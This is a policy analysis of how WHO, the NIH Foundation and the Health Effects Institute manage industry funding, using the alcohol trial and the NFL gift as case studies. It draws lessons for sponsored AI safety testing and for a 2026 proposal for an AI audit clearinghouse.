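The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) divides outside organisations into four classes: nongovernmental organisations, private sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. WHO classifies an organisation by its funding and governance as well as its legal form. A business association is a private sector entity even if it makes no profit, and so is any body that companies control. If a charity takes company money but makes its own decisions, WHO can class it as a philanthropic foundation and still apply some of the stricter rules for companies.

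Under this definition, the Frontier Model Forum, whose board represents AI companies, would be a private sector entity. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum runs, probably would be too.

The framework also distinguishes five types of interaction, which are taking part in meetings, giving resources (money, goods or free services), supplying evidence, advocacy for health, and technical collaboration such as product development. A company may be allowed in one role but not another. A drug maker, for example, can present its data at a hearing but cannot help write WHO's advice or vote on it. A company that gives money gets no say in how WHO manages the work. Adan and her co-authors left open whether a company could both fund a Network project and sit in its working group. Under WHO's rules, the company could share what it knows but could not help run the project.

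### How WHO examines an offer

When a company offers support, the WHO department concerned first checks whether the proposal fits WHO's priorities. The department looks the company up in WHO's register and can ask for details of the company's governance, assets, income, funding sources and affiliations.

A specialised unit then does two separate checks. It does due diligence on the company by comparing the company's information with press, legal and commercial sources and finding out what the company expects in return. It also assesses the risks of the particular proposal, such as whether the project would give the company an advantage over competitors, improve a bad reputation or look like an endorsement. WHO can accept the offer, accept it with safeguards or refuse it, and it can also end an existing relationship.

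The weak point is that the department that would work with the company usually makes the decision, acting on the unit's recommendation, so the people who want the money also judge whether it is safe to take. A department can also do a simplified check by itself if it considers the risk low, for example because the engagement repeats an earlier one. In 2016 Third World Network, a civil society group, criticised this shortcut because the framework leaves the criteria for "low risk" to a guide for staff.

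The register makes up for some of this. The public can see who works with WHO, what the organisation does with them and how much they give. Member states can also read a summary of the checks on each outsider and ask for the full report. A similar arrangement would let the Network's members examine a sponsor that one of them had approved. But WHO makes the outsiders responsible for the accuracy of their published profiles. If WHO later finds that a gift broke the rules, it has to return the money.

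### The direct-interest rule and its exceptions

WHO refuses to work with the tobacco and arms industries, and it does not take staff on loan from any company. Its central rule for other companies is that it may not seek or accept money from those with "a direct commercial interest in the outcome of the project" they would pay for. An affiliate's interest counts too, so a company cannot avoid the rule by paying through a subsidiary.

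The main exception is for clinical trials. A company may pay for a WHO trial of its own product if the research matters for public health and WHO asked for it. WHO's involvement must also be necessary, either for the trial to happen at all or for it to meet scientific and ethical standards. WHO must control how the trial runs and what it publishes. A second exception covers joint product development, where the company must first agree to make the product widely available, including to public health services in developing countries at a preferential price. The third covers pooled schemes that the member states set up themselves, such as the one for pandemic influenza.

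WHO may cautiously accept money from a company with only an indirect interest in a project, meaning that the project is in the company's field but would not clearly affect its business. WHO should then invite other companies with a similar interest to contribute, and be more careful the larger any one company's share is.

WHO has a stricter rule for what it calls normative work, which means setting policies, norms and standards. Companies may not support this work with money or goods, even if they have no interest in the result. The ban also covers collecting information for a standard.

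The direct-interest rule mentions only financial contributions. Donated goods and services come under more general conditions. Such donations may not support normative work or make a programme dependent on companies, and the donor may not use them in its advertising. If the donor has a commercial interest, the public benefit must clearly outweigh the risk. The difference between the rules for money and for other donations would matter for AI testing, because a cloud company could be allowed to donate computing credits even when it could not donate money.

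A company may contribute to the general costs of a WHO meeting but may not pay for particular guests to attend. One of the better arguments for outside funding of the Network is that sponsors could pay for poorer members to take part. Under the same rule, the organisers of a Network meeting, rather than the sponsor, would choose whose travel to cover.

### Earmarked money and the Gates Foundation

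WHO still reviews its dealings with outsiders under the framework. The member states asked for an evaluation of it in 2019, and WHO's Executive Board receives a report on it every January. But even with perfect compliance, donors would still have a great deal of power over WHO, because most of its money comes from voluntary contributions, which donors usually earmark for particular programmes.

*All for Health, Health for All*, WHO's brief for potential donors, sets out a base budget of $11.1 billion for 2025 to 2028. Member states' compulsory fees would cover $4 billion, leaving 64% to come from voluntary contributions. The United States has since decided to leave WHO, which is likely to make those contributions harder to raise. UN News (2026) reported that financing was among the constraints on disease detection, emergency response and polio eradication in 2025. WHO also noted in its report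 on that year that a large share of its funding was still highly earmarked.

The Gates Foundation is the best-known example of this influence. It gave WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, more than half of it for polio and vaccine-related projects, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*. Other WHO priorities, such as non-communicable diseases and health systems, received relatively little. Some grants are very specific. In October 2025 the foundation committed $18.7 million over three years to a single WHO division, which tracks health threats (Gates Foundation, *World Health Organization*, 2025).

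The direct-interest rule does not cover this because it applies to companies. Foundations have to match their gifts to priorities that the member states have approved, but they can still choose which of those priorities get money. Under the framework, WHO's programmes should avoid depending on a single source, but there is no set limit like INTERPOL's 15%. According to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, the researchers who analysed the Gates grants put much of the blame on governments for not providing the stable funding that WHO's leaders have long asked for.

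The same could happen to the Network. If its members approved a list of ten projects and let sponsors choose among them, the projects no sponsor chose would have no money. Only the governments could make sure those went ahead.

WHO also has a fund that does not allow earmarking. It pools contributions to pay for the first response to health emergencies, and it received $10.6 million between January and early December 2025. WHO publishes each contributor's name and amount, so pooling does not have to make donors anonymous. Almost all of the money came from governments, but the list includes $35,000 from the WHO Foundation and does not show who gave the foundation that money.

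### The WHO Foundation and its unnamed donors

The WHO Foundation is a Swiss charity, legally separate from WHO, that started in 2020 to raise money from companies, wealthy individuals and other private donors. It can do work that is awkward for a UN agency. After Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, a wealth management company brought the foundation five families who each gave about $1 million for WHO's work there, according to Devex's *The foundation bringing in private sector finance to WHO*.

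A company that gives through the WHO Foundation has no legal relationship with WHO. The foundation's *Gift Acceptance FAQs* explain that the foundation, not the company, is WHO's donor, that it can combine gifts from several sources, and that it tells WHO how to use each grant. *The WHO Foundation in global health governance* (Ralston, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as placing funding decisions "at one remove" from WHO.

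According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Undue influence*, Switzerland does not require the WHO Foundation to disclose its donors, so how much the public learns about them depends on the foundation's own rules. Maani, Adrion and Collin (2025) added up the donations the foundation had published for its first years in *Who funds the WHO Foundation*. The table separates large unnamed gifts from small ones and adds figures for 2024, calculated from the WHO Foundation's *Contributions 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2024*.

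| Period | Total received | Named donors | Unnamed gifts over $100,000 | Smaller gifts without names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | $28.2m | 66% | 10% | 24% |
| 2022 | $38.4m | 27% | 63% | 10% |
| 2023 | $16.1m | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| 2024 | $18.8m | 35% | 61% | 3% |

Maani and colleagues also counted the small gifts as anonymous, which gave them an anonymous share of 87% for 2023. This is a little unfair, because the foundation groups gifts below $100,000 together, and many may come from ordinary people who never asked for secrecy. The share of large unnamed gifts is more informative, and it rose steeply until 2023. The figure for the first period is less certain, since the study has 9.6% in its table but 16.8% in its text.

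In November 2025, the WHO Foundation published *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) in reply to the Guardian's reporting on "dark money" at WHO. The foundation said that it knew and vetted every donor, and it identified the largest unnamed one as the Hans Wilsdorf Foundation. This donor gave $20 million in 2022 and $11.1 million in 2023, according to the WHO Foundation's corrected tables, *Contributions 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2022* and its counterpart for 2023. Naming it reduces the large unnamed gifts to about 11% in both years. The WHO Foundation puts anonymous money at about 5% for 2021 to 2024 as a whole.

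The two sets of figures are compatible because the researchers measured what the public could see in June 2024, whereas the foundation counts donors who have since agreed to be named. The reply weakens the suspicion that companies were the source of most of the hidden money. It also shows that one donor provided about half of the foundation's income in 2022 and more than two thirds in 2023. Disclosure should reveal this kind of dependence, but the public learned the donor's name only about three years after the first of these gifts.

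The Wilsdorf money was for the foundation's own operations. Donors gave just under $40 million for operations up to the end of 2023. Maani and colleagues put this at 56% of all donations, but it is closer to 48% of the total they report. The lower figure agrees with the foundation's statement that more than half of the money was for WHO and its mission. The foundation adds that the rest was for four years of operations, because some of the money it received in 2023 was for 2024.

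Some much smaller gifts are more worrying. In 2023 the foundation received $225,000 for a WHO platform on health misinformation and $150,000 for work on children's mental health, and even the corrected table omits the donors' names. A social media company could have an interest in either subject. There is no evidence that one gave this money, but outsiders cannot rule it out. Meta openly gave $715,000 to WHO's communications department in the same year, so readers can at least judge that gift.

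### When a separate recipient helps

Suppose a company gives the WHO Foundation $300,000 for WHO's work on health misinformation. The foundation could pool the money with other donations, let WHO choose the project and publish the company's name. WHO's staff would then have little reason to please the company, and outsiders could check for a conflict of interest. But if the foundation passed the money on for exactly the project the company wanted and kept its name secret, WHO's accounts would show only a gift from the WHO Foundation. The company would have more influence than in the first case, and the public would know less than if the company had paid WHO directly.

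The foundation's current policy falls between the two. According to the WHO Foundation's *Transparency & Independence*, a committee reviews gifts above $100,000, and the foundation names donors of $100,000 or more if they give permission. The foundation describes anonymity as exceptional, but donors can still ask for it because their permission is required. Making publication a condition of every large gift would be simpler, and donors who insist on secrecy would have to give elsewhere.

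The foundation argues that some donors want privacy to avoid any appearance of benefiting from their gifts. Privacy does prevent a company from advertising its gift, but it does not rule out private influence. Maani and colleagues point out that the foundation has also promoted its "unparalleled access to WHO" to corporate partners. This makes it harder for the foundation to present itself as a barrier between those partners and the agency.

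Like WHO, the foundation excludes the tobacco and arms industries, but critics want it to refuse money from other companies too. An early gift from Nestlé caused protests, and the foundation later refused further money from the company. In *The WHO Foundation should not accept donations from the alcohol industry*, Leung and Casswell (2022) wanted it to refuse money from makers of alcohol as well. The ban on the tobacco industry evidently also leaves room for argument about retailers. In August 2026 researchers at Massey University in New Zealand objected to a gift from a retailer of alcohol and tobacco, in a letter entitled *The WHO Foundation Needs Stronger Safeguards Against Health-Harming Industries*.

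### If an AI developer paid for a test method

Suppose a developer offers a member institute $500,000 to design a standard test of how well language models resist misuse. The developer could argue that its interest is only indirect, because the institute would use the test on every company's models. But the developer knows where its own models do well. If its safeguards work best in English, a test with mostly English questions would make its model look safer than a competitor's and could help sell it. WHO's framework does not define "direct", so officials would have to judge how much the choice of method could affect the developer's business.

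WHO would not need to settle this, because it accepts no company support for normative work. A test method that the Network recommends to evaluators in many countries is much like a WHO standard, so the ban would cover the method, the background research for it, and payment through the Frontier Model Forum. For test methods, this ban is a better safeguard than the direct-interest rule because nobody has to estimate what the company hopes to gain.

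Developers could still pay at a later stage. WHO may charge companies the cost of evaluating their products against its own guidelines, which it does to advise governments and international organisations on what to buy. Similarly, governments or independent foundations could pay for the test method, and the institute could charge developers the cost of testing their models once it had fixed the questions and the grading.

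The Network could not copy the ban on in-kind support unchanged. An institute has to try out a new method on advanced models, and only developers can provide access to those they have not released. WHO's definition of in-kind contributions includes free services under a contract, so the ban would probably cover such access. The Network would need an exception, and WHO's conditions for clinical trials are a good starting point. Under similar conditions, the institute would request the access, control the work and decide what to publish. It should also ask several developers for access, because a method tried on only one company's models may end up suited to those models.

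## Industry money in US government health research: the alcohol trial and the football league's gift

Like WHO, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency for medical research, takes private money for its projects through a separate non-profit, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. In the 2010s the foundation handled two large industry gifts. Alcohol producers pledged $67.7 million for a trial of moderate drinking, and the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30 million for research on brain injuries.

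Both arrangements failed. NIH stopped the alcohol trial because some of its staff had discussed the plans with the companies long before the foundation was involved. The league objected to a scientist NIH had chosen, and NIH paid for his study itself.

### The alcohol trial

Some older studies suggest that people who drink a little have healthier hearts than non-drinkers. More rigorous studies find a smaller benefit or none, partly because they do not count former drinkers as abstainers. A randomised trial, which assigns people at random to drink or abstain, could settle the question, and evidence of a benefit would be worth a great deal to alcohol producers.

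According to its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)*, the trial was supposed to recruit about 7,800 people aged 50 and over with a raised risk of heart disease. For six years on average, half would drink about 15 grams of alcohol a day, roughly one serving, and the other half would abstain. The researchers, led from a Boston hospital, would then compare how many people in each group developed cardiovascular disease or diabetes.

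Press reports put the trial's cost at about $100 million. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), the NIH institute responsible for it, planned to pay $20 million. The $67.7 million came from private donors including Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (2018). Industry would therefore have paid about two thirds of the full cost, or 77% of the $87.7 million that NIH accounted for.

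Anyone who looked up the trial could easily have missed the industry funding. The title page of the protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Mukamal, 2017), names only NIAAA as the funder. The foundation listed the five companies on its own website, but the official trial registry and the trial's website did not mention them.

### How the companies shaped the trial before the agreement

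The companies' influence is unusually well documented because NIH published many of the emails. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) analyses the correspondence, which runs from June 2013 to February 2015.

Two researchers who wanted to run a trial approached Diageo in 2013. Diageo brought in two trade associations, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies, an industry body, later collected comments from other producers. The executives wanted to be sure that NIAAA would have a central role, because scientists would then be more likely to accept the findings. British American Tobacco's manager had hoped for a similar benefit from INTERPOL's involvement with Codentify.

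NIAAA officials thought the trial was very unlikely to go ahead without industry money, so they and the researchers had to persuade the companies that it was in their interest. One NIAAA slide, quoted in The Scientist's *NIH turned down investigators who provoked ire from alcohol industry*, called the trial "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe". *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* (Dyer, 2018) reports that government scientists also told executives the study could provide the evidence needed to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet, although the trial had not yet enrolled any patients and nobody could know what it would show.

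The companies then asked about the trial's design. Mitchell and colleagues list 14 issues they raised, including the sample size, whether breast cancer would count as an outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, and how the researchers would communicate negative results. The companies also discussed placing trial sites in countries that mattered to particular companies. One executive suggested a narrower age range. A researcher reassured the companies that an important finding "will be showing that moderate drinking is safe".

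The NIAAA staff involved hid the talks from colleagues. WRAL quoted a June 2013 email warning that a senior official due at a meeting "knows NOTHING about the possible funding source". In February 2014 a wine industry blog reported that the foundation was looking for industry money for such a trial. A senior NIAAA employee whose division should have been involved asked what was going on, and the institute's leaders agreed it was "best not to respond right now", according to MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies*. The staff also kept the foundation uninformed.

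NIAAA held a competition for the grant only after this. NIH (2018) acknowledged that two or three scientists who later led the trial had helped shape the announcement. NIAAA never presented the planned competition at an open meeting of its advisory council, where other scientists could have objected.

By the time the foundation accepted the donations, the companies had commented on the study's design and the researchers likely to win the grant had helped write the rules of the competition. NIH found no fault with the foundation's formal agreement. But donors who already like a study's design don't need formal control over it, so a firewall in that agreement would have come too late.

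The emails do not show how much the companies changed the trial's design. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives "coproduced" a biased design, but they do not trace any specific flaw to a company's request. The researchers may have made the design attractive to donors without being told to. That would be harder to prevent than direct interference, because a rule against company demands would not cover it.

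### Why NIH stopped the trial

The trial enrolled its first participants on 5 February 2018. In March the New York Times reported on the contacts with industry, using emails and travel records obtained through freedom of information requests. NIH suspended enrolment on 10 May, when the trial had 105 participants, and ended it on 15 June.

NIH had ordered two reviews. Its management office found in a preliminary report that a small number of NIAAA employees had broken NIH policy on soliciting gifts, according to The Hospitalist. A working group of the NIH director's advisory committee concluded that the early contacts with industry cast doubt on whether the planning was impartial, and that staff had steered the money to a scientist they had already chosen.

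The working group also drew on a new peer review of the design, and wrote that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". The reviewers thought the trial had too few patients and too short a follow-up to assess cancer, which can take many years to develop. Its main outcome combined several kinds of cardiovascular event but left out heart failure. If moderate drinking prevented some heart attacks but caused heart failure and cancer, the main result could still have looked favourable.

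Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency* reports that the advisory committee voted unanimously to end the trial. NIH's director, Francis Collins, doubted that the trial's results could have "sufficient credibility to influence anybody's decision-making", according to MPR News' *NIH cancels study of possible alcohol effects* (2018). NIAAA's director, George Koob, called the trial "irrevocably damaged". The researchers stood by the integrity of their decisions.

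By then, the trial had spent $4 million from NIAAA and $11.8 million from private donors. Healio (2018) reported that NIH listed Anheuser-Busch InBev as a funder only "until June 9", six days before the cancellation, so the company had apparently already withdrawn. Had NIH chosen to repair the design and continue, it might have had to do so without one of its main donors.

It is still unclear how moderate drinking affects health. A later US review reached no conclusion with high certainty, and was unlikely to do so without a randomised trial, according to the National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts*. The European Research Council is now funding a Spanish trial, described in *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events*, that will compare giving up alcohol with moderate drinking in more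 than 10,000 drinkers over four years. Research on this question evidently does not have to depend on alcohol companies, though public funders took years to step in.

### The football league's $30 million

In 2012 the NFL pledged $30 million, through the foundation, for research on brain injuries, including chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a disease found in the brains of many former athletes. NIH said at the time that the "unrestricted" gift came with no strings attached.

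NIH later awarded $16 million for a seven-year study of the disease to a team led by Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticised the league's handling of concussions. In December 2015 the sports network ESPN reported, citing unnamed sources, that the league had balked at paying because of Stern. NIH decided to fund the study itself, with no money from the league, according to WFSU (2015).

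The league's spokesman called the story inaccurate, saying that the league "did not pull any funding" and that NIH makes its own decisions (Awful Announcing, *NFL denies ESPN OTL report*). Four Democratic members of Congress then asked whether the league had "veto power" over NIH's choice of projects (Office of Rep. DeGette, *Can NFL veto funding NIH brain research?*, 2016).

In findings published in May 2016, Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded that the league had tried to use its gift to steer money away from a critic, even though its agreement with NIH gave it no say in the choice of grants. Neither NIH nor the committee staff found evidence that Stern was biased, as the league had claimed, or that he had a conflict of interest. The staff did see a conflict involving one of the league's own medical advisers. He had applied unsuccessfully for the same grant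 and then become a leading critic of the award, as the Los Angeles Times' *How the NFL tried to manipulate a government study on football* (2016) reported.

One party's staff wrote the report, and the league rejected its allegations. According to ABC7 News, the league said that its concerns had gone "through the appropriate channels" and complained that the investigators had never spoken to the doctors they accused. That complaint is fair, but the league did not deny that people connected with it had raised concerns about the award. If the agreement kept the donor out of the selection, as the staff found, it is difficult to see what channel would have been appropriate. Walter Koroshetz, who directed the NIH institute for neurological disorders, told the investigators that he knew of no other case in which a private donor had tried to intervene in this way.

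Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH* (2016) that NIH had protected the integrity of its grant review, but that its foundation "did not properly serve its role as intermediary". A useful intermediary would have reminded the league of the agreement and asked for the money.

NIH let the agreement expire on 31 August 2017. About $16 million of the gift was still unspent, according to WGBH's *NFL, NIH end partnership for concussion research with $16M unspent* (2017). That was roughly what taxpayers were paying for Stern's study. *NFL to Conduct Own CTE, Brain Research; Partnership with NIH Ends* (Chiari, 2017) reported that the league planned to run its own research on brain injuries instead.

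The "unrestricted" gift limited what the league could demand in return for its money but did not guarantee that NIH would get the money. The league could not overrule NIH's reviewers, and Stern got his grant, but NIH had to find $16 million elsewhere. A smaller agency might have chosen a less controversial scientist to avoid losing the money.

### What NIH changed

In its December 2018 response, NIH focused on the steps before an agreement. It drafted new questions for the form that staff must submit when they want the foundation's help with a project, about how often and in what way they had already dealt with potential donors. The director of their institute must sign to confirm that staff followed appropriate procedures "to the extent possible". NIH also drafted ten criteria for judging proposals, including whether the partner creates a real or perceived conflict of interest.

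NIH also adopted principles for the research itself. It must make the final decisions on trial design and analysis, and outside scientists should not help write the announcement of a competition. Each institute should discuss planned competitions in public and publish material from the workshops that inform them. NIH told its institute directors to examine their partnerships from the previous 24 months.

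These changes would have made the alcohol talks harder to hide, but they still rely on staff to report their own contacts. NIH already prohibited its employees from soliciting gifts, but some NIAAA staff did it anyway. Staff willing to mislead their colleagues might also leave meetings off a form, and a director who knew about the talks might sign it. The response does not require NIH to publish the answers. Its principles also do not say when donors must pay, so they would not have prevented the dispute with the football league.

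In a smaller change, NIH decided to keep a central record of partnerships that its institutes had declined for non-scientific reasons, such as a risk to their reputation. It wanted to stop a rejected partner from "shopping" for another institute that would say yes. An AI developer can approach any of the Network's ten member institutes, which have different gift rules, and nothing public suggests that the institutes tell each other about offers they refuse. A shared list would suit the Network well and cost almost nothing.

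### Rules for sponsored AI tests

The staff who would run a sponsored test should not ask companies to fund it. To persuade a company to pay, they have to explain why the test is in its interest, which tempts them to design a test that serves that interest. The US Commerce Department's guidelines restrict which companies officials may approach, but which officials approach them also matters. The institute could publish a description of the test and its cost, and have an office with no role in the work reply to offers. All potential sponsors would then see the same design, and none could ask for changes in return for a contribution. The institute would also be under less pressure to please sponsors if governments paid a fair share, as they do at the Health Effects Institute, which receives equal funding from the public and industry.

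The institute should also keep a contact log of its dealings with possible sponsors before they sign an agreement, and publish it with the agreement. The log would give the date, participants and subjects of each meeting, call or email. The subjects matter because talks about one project can easily spread to others. During the alcohol talks, for example, an industry executive repeatedly raised an unrelated NIAAA grant on the effects of privatising alcohol sales. The sponsor should have to supply its own list of contacts, so that the institute's managers can compare the two and notice what is missing.

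An institute could keep a workable log by recording all discussions of funding, and all discussions with companies about the design of a planned test. Logging every conversation with developers would be unmanageable, because institutes regularly talk to them about access to models. An institute also can't limit the log to sponsored projects, because it doesn't know at the outset which projects will attract a sponsor.

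The sponsor should have no veto over the testers, the questions or the report. The NFL's agreement apparently contained such a rule, but it was not enough because the league could still withhold its money. The sponsor therefore must not be able to cancel the payment or take it back. The money should also arrive before the institute chooses the testers, because a company that pays after seeing the names can reject a tester by finding a reason not to pay.

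Irrevocable payment is easy to arrange for a test that costs $500,000 and takes a year, but few companies would pay the full sum at the start for a project as large as the alcohol trial. They could instead pay a year's costs in advance, or put the full sum into an account that only the receiving body can draw on.

Finally, people with no part in the fundraising or the test should review the test's design before the institute accepts any money. NIH did not commission the review that exposed the trial's flaws until newspapers had reported on the contacts and the trial was already enrolling patients. The reviewers should ask above all whether the test could produce a result that the sponsor would dislike. A developer might pay for a test of its model's safeguards that consists entirely of single questions. If the safeguards tend to fail only in long conversations, the model will pass, even if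 every tester is honest and the developer never contacts them.

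## Separating payers from recipients: the Health Effects Institute and a 2026 proposal for AI audits

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit organisation in Boston, has funded research on air pollution since 1980 with money from vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them. Its sponsors pay into a common budget and have no say in who gets grants, whereas the companies that funded the alcohol trial had a good idea which scientists would receive their money. In September 2026 Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a similar separation for AI audits, in which developers would pay a fee and a federal body would assign the auditors.

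### How HEI keeps sponsors away from the research

HEI grew out of a 1977 change to the Clean Air Act that required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies were on bad terms with the EPA, and Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, called the research of that time "dueling, defensive science". He was HEI's president, so this is an insider's account. The EPA's administrator and the companies' chief executives wanted findings that both sides could trust, and they launched HEI in 1980.

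HEI gets half of its core funds from EPA and the rest from makers of vehicles and engines, according to the agency's *Grantee Research Project Results*. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists nineteen such companies among its sponsors, including Ford, Toyota and Cummins. HEI does not seem to have published how it divides the industry's half among them. A fixed formula, based on sales for example, would be safer than negotiation, because a company that negotiates its share every year can hint that it might pay more or less, whereas under a formula it can only pay or leave.

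The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on the members of HEI's board, so neither side can fill it with allies. Most of the 11 members in the 2025 report are academics or former officials, and none has a listed post at a vehicle maker.

The board appoints two committees without asking for the sponsors' approval. The Research Committee invites applications, gets outside experts to assess them, chooses the studies and oversees the work. The board gives final approval after checking how the committee made its choice, according to HigherGov, a website that copies federal award records. When a study is finished, the Review Committee, rather than the scientists who chose the study, examines it and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

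HEI publishes all results, including negative ones, together with the commentary. Researchers can also publish in journals, but they must give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran, which makes it hard to omit an inconvenient one. HEI also has access to the underlying data. It does not recommend policies, because its board worried that people might read later findings as support for positions HEI had already taken.

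Sponsors influence which subjects HEI studies. HEI consults them every five years on a research plan that is supposed to address their main questions. They cannot stop a particular study, but they could argue for leaving a whole subject out of the plan.

HEI, whose supporters include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, has recently published results that would not please every sponsor. One study it published in 2025 found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, and another identified oil and gas activity as the main source of air pollution around its study sites.

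### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

HEI's best-known test came in the late 1990s. A 1993 study by Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities for up to 16 years, and a 1995 study used American Cancer Society data on 550,000 adults, according to edie's *New study confirms health risks from smaller particulates*. Both linked airborne particles to higher death rates. In 1997 the EPA used the studies to justify new limits on fine particles.

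A lot of money depended on the two studies. The EPA expected the limits to save $69 to $144 billion a year at a cost of $6.3 billion, according to *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010), a critical paper from a free-market think tank. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable. The EPA, Congress and industry then asked HEI to re-examine them.

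A team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski did the reanalysis in two parts, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*. It first checked a sample of the original data for errors and tried to reproduce the published numbers, then tested whether the results held up under other statistical models. The team had access to all the data but kept the participants' identities private. In 2000 it confirmed the original findings.

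Both sides had reasons to accept this. They had requested the work before anyone knew the result, from an institute whose board they had both approved. Industry would have struggled to accuse HEI of favouring the EPA, since it paid half of the core budget. The vehicle makers also kept paying after HEI had strengthened the case for pollution rules, which is evidence that the arrangement was stable.

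However, HEI itself is the main source for the claim that the reanalysis was widely welcomed, and some critics remained unconvinced. The two studies had found death rates 26% and 17% higher with more pollution, but ten years later Arnett still dismissed the associations as weak, and he put the cost of the limits at no less than $70 billion a year. A credible institute can settle whether researchers calculated a number correctly, but people can still disagree about whether the number justifies a costly rule.

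The method would be useful for AI tests whose details are too dangerous to publish. Test questions about biological weapons, like medical records, have to stay confidential, but an independent team could rerun the test in private and publish only whether the result held up. The developer and the institute would have to agree on the team's mandate before it began, or whichever side the findings went against could reject them.

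### Oversight and the decline in public funding

Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed HEI early on. Its report *Air Quality Standards* (1986) examined HEI's structure, the credibility of its research, its cost-effectiveness and whether it had reduced disputes between the EPA and industry. Twenty-four manufacturers were funding HEI at the time. There seems to have been little public criticism of HEI's independence since, apart from attacks on the studies it has examined. The more pressing concern now is the government's half of HEI's funding.

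The EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2010 to 2015 and the same amount for the next five years, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2013) and its 2019 edition. The EPA gave another $25 million for April 2020 to March 2025. After a five-month gap, a new five-year grant of $15 million began in September 2025. That is 40% less than the previous grant, before inflation.

HEI's accounts for the year to June 2025 show the balance shifting, but they cover only the end of the old grant. The figures are in millions of dollars.

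| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry contributions | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Other | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| **Total** | **12.97** | **13.25** |

The total looks healthy because EPA contracts for energy research more than doubled, but this is project money for a separate programme on oil and gas. In December 2024 the agency announced that it planned to negotiate another such contract without competition, on the grounds that only HEI could do the work (EPA, *Pre-Solicitation Notice of Intent to Award Sole Source to Health Effects Institute*, 2024). The EPA provided 56% of HEI's total income in the year to June 2025, but its share of the money for air pollution research fell well below industry's. HEI also spent about $2.5 million more than it received.

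If the EPA spreads the new grant evenly, it will pay $3 million a year. Industry contributed $5.25 million, although HEI does not say how much of this came from vehicle makers. On those figures, the EPA would supply about 36% of the combined total. If the vehicle makers cut their payments to restore the balance, HEI would lose even more. An equal split protects HEI from dependence on one side, but it can also lead one side to cut its funding when the other does.

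The source of the public money has also changed. The EPA broke up its research office in 2025 (E&E News, *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*), and the new grant comes from its air policy office. The award record lists "energy dominance" and "American auto jobs" among the grant's goals, which shows that a government can also have an interest in the results. The record still describes independent selection and review, and there is no evidence that this has affected any study.

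In 2026 Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration wanted to make to the EPA, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*. The bill funded the agency only until the end of September, and there seems to be no public report of how the bill affected HEI. The $15 million is a signed award rather than a pledge, but the government could still terminate it, as it did with some of USAID's awards.

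### The clearinghouse proposal

AI developers normally choose and pay the private firms that assess their models. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, recorded fears that auditors would come to serve the companies that hire them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* (2025) pointed out that many assessors are small and could become dependent on a single developer. It cited Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

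*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which Garcia and Siegel Singh published with the Federation of American Scientists on 28 September 2026, proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditing firms that meet minimum standards, and the government would oversee those firms directly. Developers could opt in to a fee that would help finance the audits and give new firms a chance to enter the market. The clearinghouse would then assign an accredited auditor to each audit, so that developers could not pick a lenient one.

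The 2026 proposal compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply declare their own products safe. It states that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on tests by developers or by vendors that developers select. This is slightly overstated, since UK AISI also tests models and is neither a developer nor a vendor selected by one.

Also in September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary, and evaluators told NPR that their science is still too weak to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Assigning auditors neutrally cannot fix this weakness, because an auditor with no conflict of interest can still use a bad test.

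A federal clearinghouse would also shift some of the risk of undue influence from industry to government. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect more partisan influence on federal agencies after two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which they think weaken agencies' expertise and independence. They conclude that Congress should give agencies a meaningful role in overseeing private auditors. But the same political pressure could affect the people who accredit and assign the auditors. An administration that wanted a favourable report on a company could get one by changing the list of approved auditors.

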